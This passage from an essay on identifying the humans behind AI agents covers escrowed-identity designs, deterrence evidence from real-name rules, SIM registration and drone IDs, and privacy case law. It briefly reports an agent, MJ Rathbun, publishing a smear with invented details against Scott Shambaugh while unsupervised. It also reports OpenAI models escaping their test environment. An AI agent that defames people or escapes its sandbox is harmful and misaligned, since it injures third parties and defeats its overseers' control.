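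The biometric check has a similar gap. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which worked for 59 hours with little supervision, has nobody in front of the camera most of the time. Lin and colleagues want third parties to be able to confirm that the user explicitly authorised critical actions, but a face match at the start of a session is rather weak evidence that the user authorised something the agent did two days later.

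BAID also would not give the rival the user's name. The rival would find an anonymous entry on the blockchain and would then have to get the name from the institution that verified the user.

### Where the standards stood in late 2026

Tracing between companies depends on common standards, and these are unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, met in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), a digital-identity specialist, describes the discussions in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

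Agents came up in three IETF sessions. The OAuth group deals with letting software act for a user, and the WIMSE group with how programs on different systems prove their identity to each other. The third session, AUDIT, covered delegation and tracing agents' actions. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF normally uses to explore whether to take on new work, so it probably won't lead to a standard soon.

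OAuth and WIMSE discussed an ambiguity that matters directly to the rival hotel. OAuth gives each piece of client software an identifier, but engineers have not always been clear about whether it refers to the software or to one running copy. The distinction matters more when one agent creates a second to do part of the job than it did when a person was clicking the buttons, and the site has to decide what it needs to know about the second agent.

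Flanagan also questions whether sites need to identify the user as often as they assume. A site can confirm that an agent has authority to make a booking without knowing who granted that authority. Requests from agents can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Someone might tell an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every site received the same identifier for that person, the sites could combine their information and learn about both the condition and the job search.

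The US standards institute NIST is at an early stage too. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about how organisations could identify agents, authorise them and log what they do. The paper mainly covers agents that a company runs on its own systems, where the owner is easiest to find.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, identifies gaps in the measures that other safeguards depend on, including agent identity standards. The problem is worst on the open internet, where no single organisation can impose rules on every agent.

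China has moved faster. In June 2026 it published seven guidance documents on how agents connect, and an official justified them partly by the lack of international consensus on managing agents' identities, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The documents cover identity codes, discovery and tool use, among other things. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that officials issued the first 2,000 or so codes in July. The South China Morning Post called the codes "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*), but a code helps a victim only if somebody has linked it to a person.

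### Three ordinary ways to lose the trail

Even with good standards, an action can be hard to trace for mundane reasons such as shared credentials. If five receptionists use the night manager's login, the records will show the night manager's name no matter which of them gave the agent its task. Similarly, if an agent creates ten helpers that all sign with its key, an investigator can trace an action to the group but not to the helper that took it. Separate logins and keys solve this but are less convenient.

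An agent may also serve several people. A hotel group might put one agent in a chat channel where the managers of four hotels give it tasks. The agent has its own key and a verified owner, so every check succeeds. But the owner is the group, and the records don't show which manager asked for a given task. To identify the manager, the host would have to attach the requester's identity to each task and keep it attached when the agent combines two requests or returns to one a week later.

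Finally, a company's records may not connect an agent to its owner. The host's technical logs might show that agent 4471 made the bookings, while its billing system lists only account numbers. If the host deletes the entry linking the agent to an account when a customer closes the agent, or gives number 4471 to someone else, the logs are nearly useless for identifying the owner. The host needs to keep the history of who owned each agent for at least as long as it keeps the logs.

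### China's two-agency system

China has also built a national system of escrowed identity, which hides the names of agents' owners from businesses. It splits the information between two government agencies, so neither can identify an owner on its own.

The police side was already in place under the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which took effect in July 2025. People can get a "network number" of letters and digits that stands for their identity without containing readable personal information. Lemos (2025) reports in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* that the service is voluntary and is meant to reduce the data companies collect, but that digital-rights activists fear it will increase government control.

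The agent system adds a second agency, the State Information Center, which is part of China's main economic planning body. For an individual, the system works as follows.

1. The person asks the State Information Center for an agent identity, and its app sends them to the police service, which checks their face.
2. The police service sends back a confirmation and a reference number, but not the name. Another organisation checking the same person would receive a different number.
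3. The person links an agent. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the State Information Center registers the public one and issues a credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person.
4. The internet registry that runs China's .cn addresses gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.

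To find the owner, a legal authority compels the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for the agent's address. The authority then compels the police service to provide the name for that number.

| Who | What they hold | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Travel site | The agent's address and when it called | The owner |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to each reference number | The name |
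| Police identity service | The name behind each reference number | The agents |
| Legal authority | Both halves, after two separate demands | Anything the site didn't record |

A data breach at a travel site would expose no names, and a thief who broke into one agency would get only half of the link between an agent and a person. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that any central store of keys would be an irresistible target. Security researchers have made that objection since the 1990s, when the US government wanted to hold keys to encrypted phone calls.

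Verifying the hotel itself would be simpler, because the system checks companies against the national business register rather than with the police. The design focuses on individuals because a company's identity is mostly public.

Linking an agent to a person is currently voluntary, but services can refuse to deal with unlinked agents. The pressure to link will depend on how many services refuse.

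### Recording sessions, calls or messages

Anyone designing a tracing system has to decide how much of an agent's activity to record. The system could log each connection, each call (a single request to a service, such as a search or a booking), or each message, including its exact words.

Suppose the hotel's agent makes 300 false bookings on the travel site in one afternoon. A session record would show only that the agent was connected between two and five o'clock, so the hotel could reply that the agent was just checking prices. Call records would show 300 booking requests and the time of each. Signed messages would also preserve the false guest names and any notes to the rival, in a form the hotel could hardly deny.

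More detailed records are more expensive to keep and reveal more. If each of the host's 10,000 agents made 500 calls a day, the services they used would have to store five million records daily, nearly all about harmless activity. Recording messages would add private text that a hacker could steal.

China's system records only calls to services that ask for proof. An agent can also sign its actions and messages, but the designers had not settled whether it would routinely sign the content of a conversation. Call records seem the right default, because they would be enough to trace the false bookings. Signing messages is worth the extra burden when the words do the harm, as in the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

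However detailed these services' records are, they don't cover harm that bypasses the services. The rival's own booking page probably wouldn't ask for a proof, so if the agent had made its bookings there, the rival would again have only a network address to trace.

### What the designers concede

The fullest public account of the system comes from people with a stake in it. The account's lead author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for the agencies and registries involved. Outsiders can't reproduce or test the system, so there is little other evidence about it. But the account is unusually open about the system's weaknesses, some of which are serious.

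The largest problem is that both agencies belong to the same state. An authority with power over both can identify anyone, and no technical barrier stops it from making an improper demand. The system doesn't notify the person it identifies. Abuse is also harder to detect because, although each agency can log its own step, nobody can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace. Whoever did so would hold both halves, which are kept apart to protect privacy.

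The State Information Center can also see all the agents that belong to one reference number. It can use them to build a detailed profile of a person's activities, and then needs only one more disclosure to put a name to it. Businesses could similarly profile a single agent, because its address is the same everywhere. If an agent books one family's dental appointments, the family's identity will soon be obvious without any help from the police.

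Platforms also lose the ability to tell when two agents have the same owner, so a travel site that blocks one of the hotel's agents can't recognize the next. The State Information Center can cut off all of an owner's agents at once without learning the owner's identity, but procedure allows this only when a government agency formally requests it. The designers had not settled which agencies could make the request or how an owner could appeal.

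The system also has smaller problems. A person who passes the face check once can link any number of agents, which helps people who lend their identities for money (a later section covers them). Someone the check wrongly rejects can't link an agent at all. The system also doesn't work across borders, so a rival in England would need the Chinese authorities to act. The designers think a country with strong courts should refuse a tracing request from a country without them unless the request meets the first country's legal standards.

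The designers advise using such a system only if private companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts actually restrain the authorities. They decline to say whether China meets these conditions. I think it very probably doesn't for anyone the state itself wants to find, since Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and seldom obstruct the police. The design would be easier to defend in a country where judges regularly refuse requests to identify someone.

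### Did it launch?

The designers planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. They promised to report afterwards how many agents people had linked and how often the authorities had traced one. They said zero traces wouldn't prove that the system deterred anybody. By early December there seemed to be no public confirmation of the launch and no such figures.

Two other Chinese schemes are separate from the two-agency system and are not evidence that it is running. The July identity codes belong to the standards on how agents connect. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has opened its own agent identity network to the public, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

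### Letting the user hold the identity

The European Union is taking a different approach to digital identity in general, by letting users decide what to show. Its member states must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, a phone app that holds credentials issued by the state or other trusted bodies. Someone could prove that they are over 18, for instance, without giving their name or date of birth.

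The EU designed the wallet for people and organisations, but someone could adapt it for agents. A user could have the wallet issue a credential confirming that a verified adult is behind the agent, and the travel site could accept it without learning more about that person. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) proposes a related system in which users control their agents' cryptographic identities. Such an identity shows that the same key holder has returned, but doesn't by itself show who that person is.

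User control protects people well against both companies and the state. But it makes things difficult for the rival hotel, because a customer who ordered false bookings can decline to reveal anything. A travel site could require a name before accepting the agent, but it would then hold the names of all its honest users too. Asking the user each time is also impractical when an agent makes thousands of decisions.

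The wallet's privacy is also less complete than the law intends. EU law forbids a credential's issuer from tracking how people use it without their permission. But in the formats the EU has chosen, the issuer's signature stays the same each time the user presents a given credential. If a travel site passed that signature back to the issuer, the issuer could recognise it and identify the user. Much as in China, the law prohibits this tracking but the technology doesn't prevent it, although the EU law is stricter and EU courts are far more likely to enforce it.

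### Splitting the key among several holders

As a compromise, the travel site could receive the user's name in encrypted form, with the key divided among several independent institutions. A set number of them would have to cooperate to read the name.

Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the secret draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses at 7. A single holder learns nothing, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. A curve with an x² term takes three points to determine, so using one would require three holders. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around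 like a clock.

Splitting a key among several holders can be safer and more reliable than requiring two agencies to agree. Suppose each holder has a 90% chance of answering a proper request and a 10% chance of complying with an improper one, independently of the others.

| Design | A proper request succeeds | An improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 10% |
| Two holders, both needed | 81% | 1% |
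| Five holders, any three needed | 99.1% | 0.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. If one minister can give orders to all five, an improper request succeeds about as often as it would with one holder. The designers of China's system accept that a split key resists abuse better than their own arrangement, but they expect the state to appoint the holders in practice. They also point to the work of managing keys for a whole country and replacing lost ones.

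*Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a prototype that took 8.35 seconds to generate a key jointly and 9.7 milliseconds to issue a credential. The paper covers issuing credentials, not tracing their owners, but its results suggest that computing speed isn't the main obstacle.

A travel site would also need assurance that the encrypted name was genuine, since a customer could encrypt a false one. A cryptographic proof can show that the hidden name matches a verified credential, but no proof can show that the verified person gave the agent its task.

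### Choosing who sees the name

| Where the name is | Who can read it in normal use | How the rival gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own files | The host | A court order against the host | A leak or a careless employee exposes names |
| Two agencies | The police service, but without the link to the agent | Only through a legal authority | One state controls both |
| User's wallet | Whoever the user shows it to | The user agrees, or a site asked beforehand | A dishonest user can refuse |
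| Split key | Nobody except the user and whoever verified them | Enough holders agree | Needs several truly independent holders |

For the false bookings, the host's files are probably enough to identify the customer, and a court can weigh the rival's evidence before ordering disclosure. The customer is a hotel whose name is already on a public register, so a national system with five keyholders would be very expensive for the little privacy it would protect.

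The more elaborate designs make more sense for individuals, especially if the law made identification compulsory. Someone who uses an agent to look for an abortion clinic or contact a journalist has much more to lose than a hotel does, and may fear the state as much as any company. A split key would suit that person best if the government did not control everyone who held part of the key. If it did, a credential in the user's own wallet would be safer, but some victims would never find out who owned the agent that harmed them.

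## Does being identifiable make people cause less harm?

No one has tested a duty to name the principal behind an AI agent. The closest precedent is probably the French rule for company cars, which may have slowed drivers down in its first year. Other evidence comes from message boards, mobile phones, driving licences and drones.

Identification rules could reduce harm in two ways. People may behave better because somebody knows who they are, or because they expect someone to catch and punish them. If the first effect is strong, a host could prevent some harm just by checking its customers' identities, but if only the second matters, those checks do little until someone uses the records to find and punish offenders.

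### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their message boards. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their details until six months after a post was removed. The rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

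Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared political posts on a large web portal in the 60 days before and after the rule began. The share containing at least one of 34 swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%. In the same weeks of 2006 it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%, so the time of year doesn't explain the fall. The share barely changed on a newspaper's board where people already posted under their real names. On the portal, the share of posts with slanderous expressions fell from 31% to about 28% by the paper's own counts (the 22.73% it prints looks like a misprint).

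The improvement is real, but identification may not have caused it. A footnote in the paper explains that most large Korean websites already required a national identity number at sign-up, so the rule did not make their existing members more traceable. Publicity about the rule may have reminded them that online libel could mean up to three years in prison.

The effect of a reminder like that could wear off. According to the regulator's figures in Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007, and their share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in 2008. Cho and Kim found a larger fall over six months, from 5.58% to 3.26%, but that period included a presidential election and the number of posts more than doubled. The people posting and the subjects they discussed had probably changed too.

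It is also unclear who changed their behaviour. Among people who posted more than 15 times a month, the share of posts with swearing fell from 2.11% to 1.03%, while among those who posted once it fell only from 19% to 16%. But when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn in the month before the rule, the occasional posters improved and the frequent ones got worse. This result is tentative, because they had only 199 such people, split into six groups, but it suggests that the board became politer partly because different people were posting.

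A later comparison found more abuse on websites that checked identities. During the two-week campaign before the April 2012 election, five of 26 news sites still verified commenters. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 comments and found swearing or name-calling in 18.1% of those on the five verifying sites and 11.5% of those on the others. This is weak evidence that verification increased abuse, because the sites chose whether to keep it and just 71 people wrote almost half the comments on the five that did.

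The same study suggests that people care more about what other readers can see. Among commenters who logged in through a social-media account, which displayed their profile beside the comment, 10.7% of comments were abusive, compared with 17.0% for everyone else. These commenters had chosen to show their profiles, so they may have been politer to begin with. But *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* also found that malicious comments fell when Naver, South Korea's largest portal, started showing each user's past comments, although all other kinds of comment fell too.

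### The data theft and the court ruling

Verification also left websites holding a lot of personal data. In July 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million inhabitants, hackers stole the details of a reported 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran the websites Nate and Cyworld. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that the real-name rule made the theft worse.

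The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that preventing abuse and helping victims were legitimate aims, and that verification was a suitable way to pursue them. *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2012) gives the court's reasons for striking it down despite this.

1. Less intrusive measures were available. The police could usually trace a poster through an IP address, websites could block or remove the post, and the victim could sue. Someone careful enough to use another person's computer could just as easily use another person's name and identity number.
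2. The rule covered too many people for too long. A website had to keep a user's details indefinitely if the post stayed up, which increased the risk of leaks and treated every citizen as a potential wrongdoer.
3. The benefit was doubtful. Research that the regulator itself had submitted showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.
4. Users could go elsewhere. Some had moved to foreign websites, and others to social networks, which the rule didn't cover.

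People easily got around the rule on YouTube. In 2009 Google switched off uploads and comments for its Korean users rather than verify them. According to Global Voices, users only had to change their country setting to get both back.

The first reason applies less well to AI agents, because an IP address often leads only to the agent's host. In those cases, tracing the person after the event is a good alternative to checking everyone only if the host has kept its logs.

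The court has since distinguished between kinds of website. In 2021 it struck down a similar rule for news sites during election campaigns, in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that in 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions.

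### Registering SIM cards

Many governments require identification to buy a prepaid SIM card, mainly to make crime by phone easier to investigate. Mexico introduced this requirement in 2009 and repealed it three years later. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) summarises the Mexican Senate's reasons for the repeal. Daily extortion calls had risen by 40% between 2009 and 2010, and kidnappings by 8%. The Senate also thought it naive to expect criminals to register phones in their own names, since they could steal a phone, register one under a false name or bring in a SIM card from abroad. The police might then accuse an innocent person.

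The GSMA represents mobile operators, which have to pay for registration, so it has a reason to stress failures. The Mexican figures also have no comparison group. Drug violence was increasing across the country at the time, and extortion might have risen even faster without the register. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect.

Other governments have looked for a benefit and not found one. After the London bombings of July 2005, a British group of police, intelligence agencies and phone companies concluded that registration "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process". In 2012 the European Commission asked member states for evidence and saw no need for a common EU rule. These findings don't prove that registration never helps, since few countries have measured its effects properly.

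A register can also fail because the police hardly use it. Nigeria links SIM cards to national identity numbers, so investigators should be able to identify the owner of a phone used for a ransom call. Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* cites a source who knew of only three kidnapping investigations in which this had worked. Kidnappers there therefore have little reason to worry about being on the register.

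Mexico began operating a new register of mobile lines this year to end anonymity and reduce extortion and fraud, after its Supreme Court declared a 2021 version invalid (SCJN, 2022). Lines whose owners miss the deadline can make only emergency and public-helpline calls (Cuarto Poder, *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre*, 2026). People had linked 107.8 million lines to an identity by 5 December, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026).

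It is too early to know whether extortion will fall. El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026) reports that Mexico lost 7.6 million mobile lines in the first nine months of the year. Some were presumably spare, and some may have belonged to criminals. False registration apparently continues. El Imparcial's *¿Detectaste números desconocidos en tu CURP?* (2026) reports that the regulator warned people to cancel any unfamiliar number registered under their identity, or risk legal trouble over what someone else does with it.

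### Points for the driver or a fine for the owner

Traffic penalties make it easier to separate identification from punishment, because licence points require a named driver and an owner's fine does not.

Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records for more than a million cars in the Czech Republic. After a ticket, a car's rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%. Higher fines had only slightly more effect. Czech owners can generally pay a camera ticket without naming the driver, and nobody then gets points. A modest fine can therefore change behaviour considerably when only the owner is identified. But the owner of a private car is usually the driver or lives with the driver. In Victoria, by contrast, companies paid ten times the normal fine to keep points off their drivers' licences.

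Demerit points seem to have an effect of their own. Drivers in Quebec became more careful as they built up points and came closer to losing their licences. Money also mattered there, since traffic violations fell by 15% after 1992, when drivers with bad records began paying more for insurance.

National studies of penalty points tend to be less informative. Road deaths in Spain fell by about 14.5% after it introduced points in 2006, but governments often add policing and publicity at the same time. The Global Road Safety Facility's *Guide to the Use of Penalties to Improve Road Safety* (2023) warns that evaluations usually measure the combined effect of these measures. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, says that points may do little to change how the worst offenders drive, and that raising fixed penalties seems to work best where enforcement is already heavy.

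According to the NZ Herald, crash rates in Queensland fell significantly when officers enforced speed limits in person, and less when cameras issued the tickets. This might be because an officer always identifies the driver, but it might also be because an officer stops the car at once, in view of other drivers, whereas a camera ticket arrives by post later.

Drivers can also respond to points by breaking a different rule. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) found that after Italy introduced points, drivers mainly improved their seat belt use. They in effect kept the points they would have lost over seat belts and used them for offences they cared more about committing. Deaths among people outside the car went up. An agent's user might react similarly if a host counted only some kinds of harm, for example by switching from false bookings to false reviews.

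### Drones that broadcast an identifier

Since September 2023, most drones in the United States have had to broadcast an identifier, their position and their control station's position while flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delayed enforcement until March 2024. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a phone app, but the FAA holds the owner's name in escrow and shares it with the police.

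Police had made little use of drone identification broadcasts by June 2024, when the US Government Accountability Office found that local forces knew little about the system. The FAA had no timetable for giving police quick access to owners' names. It proposed $341,413 in penalties against 27 drone operators for violations between October 2022 and June 2024, averaging about $12,600 each. The FAA was not yet enforcing the broadcast rule for most of that period, so these cases are weak evidence of whether the rule deters anyone.

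The rule is fairly easy to evade. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt, and someone flying drugs into a prison can use a drone that doesn't broadcast an ID. Ordinary pilots comply by default because manufacturers build the feature into new drones. The rule therefore identifies careless hobbyists much more reliably than smugglers.

The position of the control station may be the most useful part of a drone's signal for police, since an officer can walk over and ask the pilot to land. But an AI agent's operator could be in another country, and a signed request would reveal only a customer number.

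### What carries over to AI agents

Customers who order false bookings, much like speeding drivers, know what they are doing and can stop, so a realistic chance of being named and sued should deter some of them. The Czech results suggest that a prompt, fairly small penalty could provide much of that deterrence. A host might deter more by tracing the first ten false bookings and charging the customer that week than a court would with a large judgment two years later.

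The effect would be smaller if customers could easily switch hosts. Koreans who moved to a foreign website lost their usual readers, which must have kept some of them on the domestic boards. The hotel loses nothing comparable by moving its agent to another host, because the agent can make the same false bookings on the rival's page from there. Requiring only some hosts to name their customers would probably displace more harm than the Korean rule did.

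Being identifiable does much less to prevent harm that the operator neither intended nor expected. In January 2025 a man flew a drone towards a wildfire in Los Angeles and lost sight of the drone, which then hit a firefighting aircraft. He later pleaded guilty. The risk of being identified might have persuaded him not to fly, but it couldn't have made him steer away from an aircraft he didn't know was there.

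MJ Rathbun's operator was in a similar position, if the operator's account is true. Fear of exposure could not have led the operator to block an attack they hadn't read. It could only have influenced earlier decisions, such as leaving the agent alone for days or keeping "Don't stand down" in its soul document. Unlike a driver, who can check the speedometer, an operator has no good way to tell how much a line like that raises the chance of a smear.

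Fear of being identified does little to prevent harm if the operator misjudges the danger. OpenAI was well known and had a great deal to lose, but it still let an evaluation continue after seeing its models escape their test environment.

Suppose agents cause 100 harmful incidents a year, 40 that users ordered and 60 that nobody expected. If a duty to name the principal reduced the ordered incidents by 28%, as much as swearing fell on the Korean portal in the first 60 days, there would be about 11 fewer. The reduction may be smaller than that, because the hotel would lose £3,000 by giving up the false bookings, while people lose nothing by giving up a swear word. Any reduction in the other 60 would have to come from operators supervising their agents more closely, and none of these studies measured anything like that.

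## What would compulsory identification cost in privacy, anonymous speech and the right to silence?

If a host had a duty to name the customer behind a harmful action, it would keep records on all 10,000 of its customers in case a victim asked about one, though nearly all of them will never harm anyone. Critics object that this exposes private lives and discourages anonymous speech, and that some users would have to give evidence against themselves. Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on similar objections in cases about file-sharing, leaflets and cars.

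### What an agent's records reveal

An agent's log can reveal more than a phone bill or a list of websites, because people give agents reasons as well as tasks. Suppose a teacher asks her agent to find a flat for one adult and one child, move a counselling session to Thursday and draft a letter to her union. Anyone who read the log could guess that she was leaving her partner and having trouble at work. If the agent made 500 calls a day, six months of records would contain about 90,000 entries.

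Supporters of a duty to name can reply that identifying someone requires very little information. To answer the rival hotel, the host only has to match the false bookings to an account, without reading any instructions. A law could require the host to keep only the records needed for that match, but the rival would then not learn what the customer had told the agent to do.

### The EU ruling on stored internet addresses

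The EU's highest court considered a similar trade-off in a case about French file-sharers. Organisations representing music and film companies collect the network addresses of people who share copyrighted files. A public authority, long known as Hadopi, gets the names behind those addresses from internet providers, sends warnings, and can refer cases to prosecutors if the sharing continues. Four digital-rights groups, including La Quadrature du Net, asked the French courts to strike the system down.

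In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the system to continue under four conditions. The table shows how they apply to the host.

| Condition | What it would mean for the host |
|---|---|
| Providers keep identities, addresses and traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation, for no longer than strictly necessary | Names, agent numbers and instructions sit in three systems, and no employee can routinely search all three |
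| Officials use the data only to identify a suspect, and may not track the person or reveal which files they looked at, except to prosecutors | An investigator can ask who ran agent 4471 at 3:12 pm, but not what else it did that week |
| If someone infringes repeatedly, a court or independent body reviews the case before officials link the name to the works shared, and a computer can't do the whole review | A judge looks at the case before anyone puts the hotel's name next to its instructions |
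| An independent body regularly checks the system for security, misuse and accuracy | An outside auditor tests how often the host's logs point to the wrong customer |

The court worried that a list of film titles can suggest someone's politics or sexuality. An agent's instructions usually reveal much more, so a cautious legislature would require the judge's review the first time anyone asked to see them.

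The ruling concerns a public authority investigating suspected crimes, so it doesn't exactly fit the false bookings, where the rival is a private business that wants its money back. The separation is also weaker inside one company than between an internet provider and a government office, because an administrator at the host could presumably join the three systems in an afternoon.

The groups that lost think the conditions are too weak. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) criticises the court for authorising mass, automated access to people's identities for petty purposes and without a judge's prior approval. That fairly describes what happens to a first-time infringer. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* also describes the judgment as a partial retreat from the court's earlier strictness. The court is unlikely to reverse itself soon,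 because all its judges sat together, which EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) notes they do only in exceptionally important cases.

### How the ChatGPT logs found a second use

A host that stored logs to trace wrongdoers might have to hand them over for some other reason. This happened to OpenAI when the New York Times and other publishers sued it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had kept ChatGPT conversations in the ordinary course of business, and the publishers, who weren't accusing any user of anything, wanted them as evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles.

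In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, OpenAI didn't tell its users until 5 June, about three weeks later. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the obligation ended on 26 September, but that the Times still wanted a set of data from April to September.

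The publishers also won the 20 million de-identified conversations mentioned earlier, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the publishers' work instead, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The sample therefore includes people who never asked ChatGPT about the news. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

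The courts gave users some protection. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's orders in January 2026 because she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI holds. It excluded business customers and anyone who reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface, as hosts running agents usually do, but the preservation order had covered that interface too.

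Removing names protected ChatGPT's users because the publishers didn't need to know who they were. It wouldn't work for logs that exist to identify people. If the teacher's host kept such logs, her husband's divorce lawyer or her employer might ask for the ones under her name.

A company that deletes logs to protect its users also takes a legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting conversations. Users can't rely much on the terms of service either. When a user sued OpenAI over privacy, the company replied that she had agreed it could disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

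### The right to hand out an unsigned leaflet

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a new school tax at a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them herself and signed some only as "concerned parents and tax payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever was responsible for it, and the state elections commission fined her $100. McIntyre died before the case reached the Supreme Court, and her executor pursued it.

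In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. The majority treated an author's decision to stay anonymous as part of the freedom of speech, much like deciding what to leave out of the text. Because the law restricted political speech, Ohio had to show that it was narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest.

Ohio argued that the law helped voters judge a leaflet by telling them who wrote it, but the majority thought a stranger's name would add little. Ohio also wanted to deter fraud and libel, which the majority accepted was important. But Ohio already had laws against lying in a campaign, and the majority found this one far too broad, since it covered true leaflets as well as false ones, and lone individuals as well as organised campaigns.

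Scalia (1995) dissented in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, pointing out that every state except California had some version of Ohio's law. He also argued that people mostly use anonymity to avoid accountability. MJ Rathbun's operator is a good example, but McIntyre isn't, because her leaflets contained nothing false.

The decision would probably rule out a law that made every agent display its principal's name on political posts, but the decision is a weaker objection to a duty that applies only after harm. The majority accepted that a state's interest in enforcement might justify "a more limited identification requirement", and a host that keeps names private until a judge asks for one interferes with speech far less than Ohio did.

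### What a plaintiff must show before unmasking a speaker

American courts have developed tests for when a plaintiff can learn an anonymous speaker's name. The best known is the five-step test that a New Jersey appeals court set out in *Dendrite International v Doe* (2001), in which a software company wanted to identify someone who had criticised its accounting on a Yahoo message board.

1. The plaintiff tries to notify the speaker, for instance by posting on the same message board, and allows time for a reply.
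2. The plaintiff identifies the exact statements that were allegedly unlawful.
3. The complaint states a valid legal claim.
4. The plaintiff produces enough evidence to support each part of the claim.
5. The judge weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite lost because it couldn't show that the posts had harmed it.

In *Doe v Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware wanted to identify a blogger who had attacked his character and mental state. The state's Supreme Court kept the requirements for notice and evidence but dropped the final weighing, which it thought added nothing. It also excused plaintiffs from proving what the speaker knew or intended, since they can hardly do so before knowing who the speaker is. The councillor still lost, because the court thought readers would take the posts as opinion.

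### If an agent wrote the words

Neither test was designed for speakers who haven't read their own speech. But someone who tells an agent to write a leaflet against a school tax, and approves the result, has much the same claim to anonymity as McIntyre, who used a computer and paid a printer. The majority in her case also quoted an earlier ruling that the value of speech to the public doesn't depend on its source.

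MJ Rathbun's operator would have a harder time claiming a right to anonymous speech. *McIntyre* protects an author's choice about what to include, and the operator claimed to have made no such choice. Asking a judge to protect their anonymous speech would mean claiming the attack on Scott Shambaugh as their own. If they denied writing it, they would have no speech to protect, except perhaps the decision to run an opinionated agent. The law here is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

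The operator might benefit anyway, because both tests depend mainly on whether the plaintiff has a good case. Shambaugh could quote the exact statements. A judge would probably treat the accusations of prejudice and insecurity as opinion, but the invented details could be false statements of fact. Under the Delaware test, Shambaugh wouldn't have to show at this stage what the operator knew. If the details damaged his reputation, he would have a reasonable chance of getting the operator's name.

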